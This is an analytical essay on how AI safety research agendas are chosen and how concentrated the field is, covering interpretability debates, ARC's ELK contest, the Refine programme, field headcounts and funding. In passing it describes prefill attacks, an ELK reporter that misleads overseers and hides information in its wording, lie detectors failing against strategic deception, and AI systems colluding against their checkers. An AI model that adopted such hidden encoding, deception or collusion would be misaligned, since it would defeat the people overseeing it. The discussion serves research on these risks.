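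The team's larger concession is that basic science may have heavier tails, meaning that a few rare successes account for most of its value. If so, a short deadline could remove the projects that matter most, and we could learn little about the loss from the average project. Team members disagree about how much weight to give this. They agree that some of the field should do undirected work, but expect too many people to choose it because they enjoy it. They also admit that they find it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering is overcrowded. The same discussion included Ngo's objection about unplannable breakthroughs and Shah's defence of incremental progress.

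David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) answered the team with a story about Venetian glass. Glassmakers near Venice made spectacles, and Galileo ground the same glass into telescope lenses. Venice's senators doubled his salary because he could show them distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the major questions in astronomy for years, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story suits a mixed strategy quite well, since the telescope came from practical work and Galileo pointed it at the sky because of a question he already had.

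### Gao's and Steinhardt's replies

A few days after *A Pragmatic Vision*, OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the resulting picture can mislead. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail, which matters if future AI is very different from today's.

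Gao still wants research to have feedback. He wants researchers to explain a feature in words, replace the real activations with ones predicted from the explanation, and see whether the model still works. They can also isolate a circuit, the small part of a network thought to produce some behaviour, and check that it still produces that behaviour when they disable the rest of the network. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones and have plenty of room to improve.

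As evidence of progress, Gao compares his group's work with a 2022 study that explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels. His group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this by training new models to be easy to understand, which Gao acknowledges makes the comparison harder. He expects that such methods could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's very small first language model from 2018, and that studying it would help with larger models.

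One commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a capable AI contains too much detail about the world for any person to grasp. The commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious if Gao would settle for good answers to particular questions. Another defended Gao, arguing that partial methods are limited because developers who train a model against a warning sign may teach it to hide the sign.

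Gao and DeepMind's team both want experimental evidence, but they disagree about whether a test of understanding is enough. DeepMind's team also wants researchers to show that the understanding helps with something else. The history of sparse autoencoders favours this view, because better scores on an internal measure were weak evidence of usefulness. Gao's tests are still stricter than measuring reconstruction error, because a circuit alone has to keep the model working.

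In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that partial methods neglect how networks build complex things out of simpler ones, and that people may be unable to fully understand a network. He proposes training AI assistants to interpret networks instead. In his group's example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. Researchers can check many of the answers, and they can improve the assistant by giving it more data and computing power.

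People would then rely on an assistant that understands the model better than they do, and the short list is supposed to let them check its work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* questions a related kind of tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, because the network that writes the description may make up the reasoning that people want to monitor.

### When the proxy drifts

Performance on a proxy task can become another misleading score. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such cases but fail against a model that deceives strategically. The team recommends regularly looking for ways the task could diverge from the North Star, and changing the task if it does. It doesn't say how a team that has worked on a task for a year would notice the divergence,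 or who else should check for it.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* described how this could happen with prefill attacks, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The method can work very well on current models, perhaps because they don't recognize it. A more capable model might, so success today could be poor evidence that the method will work on later models. The commenter suggested training a current model to recognize prefills and testing the method on it. A defender of the pragmatic approach agreed that researchers can use a specially trained model to test one narrow expectation, but doubted that they would discover much by exploring such an artificial case.

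### A new shared bet

When DeepMind changed direction, nobody set up a similar team to spend 2025 improving sparse autoencoders, so nobody knows what such a team would have found. The models also changed. Before 2025, researchers had seen only minor signs that models recognised tests, so the Sonnet 4.5 project wouldn't have been possible when the work on sparse autoencoders began. Some of the success that DeepMind's team credits to its new approach may come from having more interesting models to study. The criticism of the earlier period holds up better, because researchers could have tried probing and unlearning in 2023.

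Many researchers could also converge on the new approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* already lists pragmatic interpretability as an agenda, with steering and probes as its typical tools. If several companies steer their models with similar sentence pairs before release, and this changes something besides the models' awareness of being tested, the companies could all misjudge their models in the same way. Choosing different proxy tasks wouldn't prevent this if they all relied on the same kind of steering.

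So far, not all interpretability researchers have moved to targeted tasks. DeepMind's team asks only for more pragmatic work than there was in 2025 and wants reverse-engineering to continue as one of several approaches. Gao was still pursuing reverse-engineering at OpenAI, and a commenter on his essay was glad that the two companies were trying different approaches, provided that both kept publishing.

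## Programmes that set one target and programmes that sought new agendas

The rush to sparse autoencoders was unplanned, but in 2022 two organisations deliberately tried, in opposite ways, to influence what newcomers to alignment worked on. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published one precise problem and offered money for ideas. Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, paid five people to spend three months looking for research agendas unlike anyone else's.

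### The diamond in the vault

ARC calls its problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains it with a diamond in a vault. An AI operates a complicated set of traps to keep thieves out, while people watch through a camera. As in Christiano's example of an AI that tampers with cameras, a model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each plan, and people choose plans with good forecasts. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, so that people would see nothing wrong. But the predictor would have to take the picture into account to forecast the video correctly, so it should contain information that the diamond is gone.

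The obvious remedy is to train another model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can only train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. One, the direct translator, gives the answer that the predictor's internal state implies. The other, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the camera is misleading, which is when people most need the reporter and have no reliable answers to train it on. Solving ELK means finding a training method that produces the direct translator.

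ARC applied Christiano's worst-case standard and listed nine features of possible worlds that a method had to handle. For example, honest translation might take far more computation than guessing what a person would believe, and tampering with the camera might be impossible to detect afterwards.

### 197 proposals

Entrants could win money from the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* without solving the problem. A proposal earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed, so that ARC had to think of a new one. An idea that ARC hadn't considered could earn $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to break. Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, said the contest was mostly a way to find people to hire, since ARC then consisted of Christiano and one colleague. He also recommended it to people who would never work there, because they could submit a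 single proposal and soon learn how it failed, which is feedback that alignment theory usually lacks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and $70,000 in prizes. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals by the end of the contest. ARC awarded $274,000 in all, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but no $50,000 prize.

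ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them. For six families, it credited people or teams by name.

| Idea | People or teams credited |
|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers are useful to another AI | 16 |
| Penalise the reporter for relying on too many parts of the predictor | 6 |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors | 3 |
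| Compress the predictor's state so that it no longer reveals what a person would believe | 2 |
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the world changes a little | 1 |
| Use the reporter to alter one fact inside the predictor, and check that its other answers still make sense | 1 |

The most popular idea was to reward the reporter for giving information that another AI could use, perhaps to guess the predictor's internal state. An honest reporter would earn this reward because it passes on information that the video doesn't contain. The counterexample is a reporter that falsely tells people the diamond is safe and encodes the useful information in its choice of wording. Entrants tried to block this by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. The reporter could then hide the code in its answers to questions that the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening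 on the dark side of the moon. ARC thought this second trick required a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave prizes to proposals that forced it to use that trick and honourable mentions to those that the simpler trick defeated.

Sam Marks, whose later work on alignment auditing also proposes a shared target, had the idea of penalising answers that switch suddenly when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a thief hides the theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, and does this faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The events in the room are almost the same as in the previous attempt, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", so the penalty should count against it. Applying the penalty requires measuring how much the world has changed, and the simplest way is to compare the predictor's internal states. But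 the predictor might store facts as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence would then change its state only slightly while representing a large change in the world, so the penalty would count against honest answers too.

### Did the entrants think alike?

ARC found some new tricks and perspectives in the submissions, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This convergence may reflect the design of the contest rather than correlated thinking among the entrants. They had all read the same long report, in which ARC worked through several strategies and explained why each failed. ARC had also told them that better data probably wouldn't be enough and that it was most interested in methods that looked inside the model. People who thought it was a mistake to focus on the worst case had little reason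 to enter.

People also converge when a problem is well posed. If sixteen students try the same substitution on a hard maths exercise, they may all have noticed that it is the natural thing to try. The contest can't separate this explanation from the other one, because it had no comparison group of people who knew the problem but hadn't read ARC's attempts. I would need such a group, or the same people's answers to a problem that ARC hadn't framed, before treating the convergence as evidence about how the field thinks.

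The cause of the overlap matters less to the chance that somebody solves ELK. Sixteen versions of an idea that all fail on the same counterexample raise that chance little more than one version would. ARC paid for 197 proposals and got perhaps a dozen distinct ideas, but at about $1,400 per proposal this was still a cheap way to learn which ideas people reach first. It also helped with recruitment, as Jacob Hilton, one of the prizewinners, now works at ARC.

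### What became of ELK

ARC did not adopt any of the prizewinning proposals as its plan. Other groups studied the problem more experimentally, and EleutherAI's *Interpreting Across Time* lists a project on reading what a model knows directly from its activations. ARC turned to explaining why a model behaves as it does. If researchers could explain why the predictor usually forecasts a diamond, they might notice when it forecasts one for a different reason, such as a picture in front of the lens. This use of explanations is the optional last part of ARC's current plan, and in 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that it was mostly deferred.

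ARC has meanwhile chosen the narrower target of beating random sampling at estimating a network's average output. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, credit this more concrete goal with most of ARC's progress in 2025, which was faster than Neyman had seen there since 2022.

A precise target also makes it easier to discover a mistake. The squared error of random sampling after t samples is proportional to 1/t, so its total over all t grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a method whose total stays finite, which would make it slightly faster than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) gives such methods for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. It does not refute ARC's basic principle that some method can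 at least match sampling. A counterexample could not refute the hope of explaining a model's reasons as clearly, because nobody has stated that hope precisely.

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also ran a new contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to estimate the average outputs of random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes ARC's earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to its agenda. This time a computer scored every entry. ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling, but *A technique census of Phase 1*, by a participant, found that improved forms of sampling did best among the published methods. ARC's own kind of method did badly on the contest's 32-layer networks. The leading teams published nothing, and their scores were so good that it was hard to tell whether they had estimated the outputs better or matched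 random errors in the answer key.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had prepared for the possibility that the best-scoring methods would not be the most informative. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method ARC learned the most from, regardless of score. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced stricter rules about code and a switch to networks that were wider and half as deep.

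The census also gives some support to the innocent explanation of the convergence in 2022. Two teams independently used a known mathematical design to build the same set of 66,048 directions in which to test a network. They had a precise problem, and a good solution was available. But ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, so the teams may also have got the same suggestion from similar models.

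### Refine

Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's programme, wanted researchers to pursue different approaches. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argues that no existing approach seemed likely to solve alignment fully, and that difficult discoveries often come from combining evidence gathered from many angles. He thought training programmes were holding this back because newcomers absorbed established researchers' assumptions about what the problem was, which made it hard to explore anything very different. People who tried to work alone got hardly any feedback, and others never started because they thought they had to master mathematics, machine learning and everything already written on alignment.

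Shimi's answer was Refine, which ran from August to October 2022. Its five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people can know anything about alignment, then ten weeks developing their own ideas. They discussed each idea's assumptions, strengths and limits with Shimi, then either developed it further or wrote it up and started on another. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor, one who tries to see the merits and faults of almost any approach and has no agenda to pass on. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Hubinger, agreed to judge at least some of the results.

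The programme exposed participants to some of the influence it was designed to keep out. Before it began, they read essays by Christiano, Wentworth, Hubinger, Soares and the researcher Andrew Critch, two of whom were also judges. Participants probably needed some shared background to work on alignment, but they got it from the people whose approaches they were supposed to depart from.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants ended up pursuing research radically different from established approaches. Two were pursuing research of their own, one was still working out a direction, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before doing alignment research. They had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme. Several researchers thought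 the participants had come to understand the alignment problem deeply, but some of the five had already been working on it, and other researchers were more critical.

Shimi blamed the way he had run the programme. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where many alignment researchers already meet, so he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. The participants' ideas about AI were not diverse, even though none of them were British or American. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for four traits: eagerness to start on conceptual work at once, tolerance for the hardships of independent research, the ability to generate ideas, and readiness to learn from mistakes. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these traits.

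His last explanation was that participants should have built a detailed model of the alignment problem sooner. He would have had them write out theories of change, look for holes in existing models and survey current research broadly. This might have saved much of the effort he spent helping them connect their ideas to alignment. It would also have made Refine more like the programmes he had criticised, because surveying current research is one way newcomers pick up current assumptions. Shimi could have given participants a detailed understanding of the problem and kept them independent of those assumptions only if people can learn why a problem is hard without also learning how others think about it. Refine was too small to test that.

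He later doubted the goal itself. He thought that by training people to find new agendas, he was leaving the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. That might make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he led a team at Conjecture that studied the question directly, and he thought most other people who ran training programmes were better at running them than he was. His decision not to run a second cohort was partly about the best use of his own time, so it is only weak evidence that nobody should look for new agendas.

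Three months was also a short time in which to judge. Two participants later helped found research groups. Tamsin Leake started Orthogonal, which works on giving an AI a mathematically stated goal, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus, which studies how networks develop during training. People can disagree about how new these agendas are and how much Refine contributed to them, but a count taken a few weeks after the programme couldn't have included either agenda.

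### Other ways to find new agendas

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, tried to fix the problem Shimi noticed in his applicants. It recruits researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society, and connects them with people in AI safety. Shimi thought that its group was more diverse than Refine's, but that it had trouble attracting people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. Its aim also differed from Refine's, since a biologist can bring useful knowledge to an existing agenda without starting a new one.

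AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, looks for ideas that few others are pursuing, rather than for unusual people, and tests them in its "neglected approaches" programme. In one project, researchers train a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, hoping to make it less deceptive, and they have reported fewer deceptive answers in simple test scenarios. This result is evidence about one idea. Judging the policy of pursuing neglected ideas would also require knowing how many others the company tried and dropped.

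AFFINE, a month-long seminar for thirty people in 2026, went further than Refine and asked for no research output. Its organisers think that funding and prestige reward visible results, and that people who must produce something within months will adopt an existing way of thinking too early. They also expect AI systems to improve faster at solving well-specified problems than at working out what the problem is, which would make people's ability to work out the problem more valuable. Participants taught each other, using an app that showed who could explain which topic, and spent much of their time at whiteboards.

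At first, participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers solved this by telling them that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing experimental, and nothing that anyone could make much progress on in a month. So AFFINE had no target problem, but its organisers had a view about what kind of work mattered. Its mentors included Garrabrant's co-author Demski, Ngo, one of Refine's judges and one of Refine's participants. Participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on how they understood alignment. The organisers warned against relying on these numbers. They had wanted to help people think freely, which they couldn't measure.

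MATS, a much larger training programme, uses the design that Shimi was trying to get away from. Each fellow joins a stream, usually built around a mentor's research. Shimi called this an "accelerated PhD" and thought it was good at producing researchers for existing agendas. MATS has more conventional results than the other programmes. According to MATS, fellows in the summer 2024 cohort contributed to a paper on debate that won a best-paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and one fellow co-founded an organisation that builds interpretability tools.

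In 2023 one of MATS's directors answered a critic who wanted the programme to teach more philosophy of science. The director said MATS didn't try to maximise originality, and expected good original research to come from broad knowledge, technical skill and careful reasoning about evidence. Fellows could discuss their research strategy with staff who worked separately from the mentors, and MATS was planning workshops on originality. Such discussions give fellows a second opinion, but fellows still start from a mentor's idea of the problem. MATS has since added a theory track, which it says aims for lasting conceptual progress instead of experimental results on today's models.

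The critic thought Shimi was wrong to want many more approaches. Because little time was left, the critic argued, five to seven conceptual approaches might be enough, or even fewer, and most people should help develop those that already had momentum. The critic expected a combination of these to cover nearly everything that matters, so that no wholly new idea would be needed. The MATS director was less sure, and saw some chance that alignment would require a radically new paradigm. If the critic is right, Refine's result of zero out of five matters little.

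### Why the results are hard to compare

Participants in both the ELK contest and Refine chose to take part and mostly came from the same community, so neither programme isolates the effect of a shared target. ELK entrants had a target and converged, while Refine's participants had none and still stayed close to established approaches. Their common background could explain both results. The organisers also judged their own programmes, each by a different standard. ARC asked whether a proposal required a new counterexample, Shimi asked whether an agenda was radically different, and AFFINE asked whether participants valued the month.

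Refine's result is also compatible with very different success rates. If each participant had a 5% chance of producing a radically new agenda, there would be a 77% chance of getting none from five people (0.95⁵). Even if each had a 20% chance, which would be a remarkable success for a training programme, about a third of such cohorts would produce none. The chance of getting none falls below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if each participant's chance of success is above about 45%.

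A fairer test would randomly assign suitable applicants to a mentor with an agenda or to a generalist, then have outside judges compare their work several years later without knowing who was in which group. If the true rates were 5% in one group and 10% in the other, each group would need about 435 people, or 87 cohorts the size of Refine, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

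## How concentrated AI safety research is and whether its methods fail together

A cohort of five people can't show whether AI safety research as a whole is concentrated. That requires a count across the field. People who call the field concentrated may mean that researchers work on the same topics, hold the same beliefs, or get their money from the same few funders. Any of these can be true without the others. One donor might fund a hundred unrelated agendas, and people who disagree about almost everything might all study the same model. Even if the field were concentrated in all three senses, its methods might still fail at different times. Whether they fail together is what matters to a company that relies on several methods to back each other up.

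### What people work on

The fullest count is *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, by the research firm Arb Research. Its compilers collected more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, mostly from the year to November 2025, kept about 800, and sorted them into roughly 70 agendas. Software grouped the papers poorly, so the compilers drew the boundaries themselves, based on shared methods, aims or leaders. They spent about two hours on each entry.

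They also estimated the number of full-time staff for most agendas. Their estimate was 1–10 people for natural abstractions, the theory of concepts that Wentworth works on, and 50–100 for sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders. The largest agenda, with more than 500 people by their estimate, is "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on better or worse outputs. Most AI companies have teams doing this.

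A common way to summarise such figures is the effective number of agendas, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If four agendas have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the researchers, the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, and the effective number is 3.3. The field is about as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized agendas.

The review has staffing estimates for 64 agendas. Taking the middle of each range, or the minimum where a range has no upper limit, gives a total of about 2,500 people and an effective number of 17 agendas. The effective number falls to 8 if 1,000 people work on iterative alignment instead of 500, and excluding that agenda raises it to 34. How concentrated the field looks therefore depends largely on how many company staff count as alignment researchers.

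The effective number also depends on how finely the compilers divided the field. They grouped the agendas under seven broad headings, and adding up the same estimates by heading gives only 3.2.

| Part of the field | Approximate staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling models' behaviour | 1,110 | 44% |
| Interpretability and related work on models' internals | 660 | 26% |
| Evaluations, or tests of what models can and will do | 530 | 21% |
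| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 60 | 3% |
| Safety among many AIs and many people | 50 | 2% |
| Using AI to align AI | 50 | 2% |
| Theory | 40 | 2% |

The smaller rows are probably too low, because they leave out agent foundations, which belongs under theory, and debate, which belongs under using AI to align AI. Neither has an estimate. The larger rows probably count some people twice. For instance, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same range of 30–60 staff and the same list of ten example researchers. These errors would still have to be very large to close the gap between theory and the three biggest rows.

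Counting papers gives a different picture of what is popular. The review lists 44 outputs on sparse coding from the year Google DeepMind's team mostly stopped working on it, and only three on pragmatic interpretability. Papers appear months after people choose their projects, so this count may reflect what was popular the year before.

The compilers warn that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. Someone who spends two years exploring a confusion may have no papers, so the count will miss many such people and make the field look narrower than it is. It may also miss work that AI companies never publish, which could make the field look less dominated by companies than it is.

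The entries also contain mistakes. Someone from AE Studio, the company with the "neglected approaches" programme, found that the company's entry contained three invented titles on links to real work, and a criticism that didn't exist. The compilers, who had used language models to help process the links, corrected the entry.

These reviews also cannot show whether the field is becoming more concentrated. The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the compilers attribute this partly to a more thorough search. They estimate that the field grows by about 20% a year. They also redraw the categories every year, so an agenda may appear to split or merge while the people in it continue the same work.

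### What researchers believe

Interviews suggest more disagreement than the headcounts do. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research group FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe and what the field had got wrong. The interviewer found the field more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think.

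Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, with some changes, and four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Not every topic came up in every interview, so the others didn't necessarily hold a view in between. When asked about mistakes, some complained of too much theoretical argument, and others of insularity and too little independent thought. A handful objected to the interview project itself, because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work would have an impact.

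The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which explains some of this disagreement. But the sample also left out some views. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it, and every interviewee took the possibility of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously.

The interviewees disagreed about the future but were mostly excited by the same research: mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' behaviour, and governance. One reason may be that such work is useful on many different assumptions. Another is that researchers study the systems they have. Two of the seven who expected human-level AI to resemble current language models thought the field should concentrate on that case however likely it was, because nobody can run experiments on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. This is sensible for each researcher, but if human-level AI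 turns out to be different, it could catch them all unprepared. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and wondered whether people were now making the same mistake with language models.

A larger survey found similar preferences. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report answers from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom AE Studio recruited through the forum LessWrong. Respondents were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theory. Yet they generally didn't think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

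Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because these areas offer measurable, prestigious progress, and that the field has settled on a local optimum, a choice better than its near neighbours but not the best available. They take the survey as support for neglected approaches, which AE Studio pursues. The answers fit this view but don't test it, because a researcher could believe both that existing agendas leave gaps and that most ways of filling them are hopeless. The survey also asked people to rate research directions from an earlier edition of the *Shallow Review*, so it couldn't measure enthusiasm for an approach that the compilers had missed.

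Respondents also guessed their colleagues' answers. They were accurate about which research directions were popular, but not about some of the beliefs that might justify pursuing them. For example, most didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years but thought their colleagues did. This matters for correlated agendas because people who defer to their colleagues may be deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist. Someone might drop a ten-year theoretical project because they believe their colleagues expect AGI in three years, when most of those colleagues privately think there is time for it.

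Later surveys haven't settled how far beliefs overlap. CaML's 2026 survey, *What is the alignment community thinking*, polled core researchers and the wider community on controversial questions, including what AGI would mean for animals. CaML described it as an initial probe to start discussion. One commenter pointed out that close to half of the "core researchers" worked on animal welfare or on preventing astronomical suffering, a mix very different from that of the whole field. CaML agreed that its panel leaned that way. A group that recruits respondents through its own contacts will tend to over-represent people who share its interests, and LessWrong could have skewed AE Studio's sample in a similar way.

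### Who pays

Funding for AI safety research is easier to measure than researchers' beliefs, and it is more concentrated than research topics. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m (72%) | $1,000m (54%) |
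| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m (13%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m (11%) | $200m (11%) |
| Macroscopic | $30m (5%) | $100m (5%) |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100m (5%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m (6%) | $64m (3%) |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m (2%) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m (3%) | $40m (2%) |
| Five smaller funders | $17m (3%) | $53m (3%) |

The effective number of funders was 1.8 in 2025 and should rise to about 3.0 in 2026. So funding is becoming less concentrated, even though Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to more than double its giving.

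These figures are rough. According to a note in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the $409 million covers only public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, and nobody outside Coefficient knows how much it gave privately. The $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so some will go to risks other than AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total also covers other causes; about 86% of it went to AI in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. By November, the OpenAI Foundation hadn't published a list of the grants it had been finalising in June. Without its $250 million, the effective number of funders for 2026 would be 2.4.

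Some of the funders also depend on the same donors. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He and Jaan Tallinn, that fund's original donor, are both funding Lightcone Commons. Applicants rejected by Coefficient can still apply to the other two, but all three would have less to give if Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety.

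A list of several funders can hide how much a group relies on one of them. Epoch AI's *Support us* page shows that in October 2026 Coefficient gave the research group $22.7 million for general support, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $451,000. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters but doesn't divide the total among them. Three of the five (Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences) are in Manifund's table.

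Several people can independently decide how to spend one donor's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets around 40 people approve faster grants from budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each, so an idea can get money even if only one of them likes it. Coefficient made 232 grants in the two funds in 2025, but it usually finds them through its own research. Its grants could therefore more easily share a blind spot, although the number of grants doesn't show whether they do.

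### Inside the companies

Manifund's table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. The *Shallow Review* puts safety teams at under 5% of staff in each of five large companies, and under 1% in one of them. But these companies are so big that they employ much of the field, including most of the 500 or more people working on iterative alignment.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers describe why AI safety work has moved from universities to AI companies. A university can't afford to train a leading model, and many researchers believe they need to be inside a company to study one. The article gives no headcounts, so it doesn't show how many researchers have moved.

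Working for a company can narrow what researchers study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances, not scientific quality. Researchers who expected trouble getting permission to publish a result had less reason to start the project. If several companies discourage the same embarrassing questions, the field will neglect those questions without anyone having decided that it should.

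Outside the companies, funding, friendship and shared offices closely connect people in AI safety. Transformer argues that this makes collaboration quick but also lets research gather in a few clusters. It quotes researchers who worry about groupthink in studies of scheming, where an AI hides its goals from the people supervising it, because a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient, also paid for the *Shallow Review*.) A mistake could spread through these ties, but they aren't evidence that one has, and some of the sharpest criticism of research on scheming and interpretability comes from people in the field.

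### When money is plentiful

Much of this funding comes from the effective altruism movement. Some people in the movement argue that, as funding grows, funders should worry less about making bad grants and more about never funding some kinds of good work. A bad grant is less likely to take the place of a good one when money is plentiful. Funders ask applicants to explain in advance what they will produce and why it will help, which is hard for somebody whose project is to find the right question. Each rejection may be reasonable, but together they may exclude a whole type of research.

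Judgement is scarce as well as money, which weakens this case for funding more exploration. Coefficient has the equivalent of about 75 staff for AI safety, or one for every $13 million it expects to give in 2026. The Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million with about one staff member. Staff with that much to give away may prefer a few large grants to familiar organisations over many small ones to strangers, so more money could make the omissions worse.

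Giving many people small grantmaking budgets would help, as would judging exploratory projects by their results after six or twelve months instead of by their promised results. But neither guarantees variety. If the new grantmakers come from the same circles as the old ones, they may find the same people promising.

### Defence in depth

Suppose a company protects a model with ten safety methods, each of which has a 10% chance of failing, and that disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, the chance is 10%. The company would then be better off with one method that failed 1% of the time.

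*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) explains defence in depth, the practice of having several protections so that one can work when another fails. Engineers rely on it in nuclear power stations and most other safety-critical technology. People often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. It appeals to AI companies because no current alignment technique is reliable enough to trust alone.

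Dung and Mai examined how far seven safety techniques share the same weaknesses, including reinforcement learning from human feedback and debate between AI systems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model following written principles rates the answers in place of people. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that represent concepts such as honesty, then changes those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, a new AI learns to do what the person and helpers did together, and the process repeats.

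They then considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- **Cost:** companies are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people using one to check another.
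- **Emergent misalignment:** narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, as the insecure code did.
- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but applies the lesson dangerously elsewhere.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
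| Human feedback | – | prone | prone | – | prone | prone | prone |
| AI feedback | – | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Weak-to-strong | – | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Debate | unclear | prone | – | prone | prone | prone | prone |
| Representation engineering | – | – | prone | – | – | – | prone |
| Scientist AI | prone | unclear | – | unclear | – | – | – |
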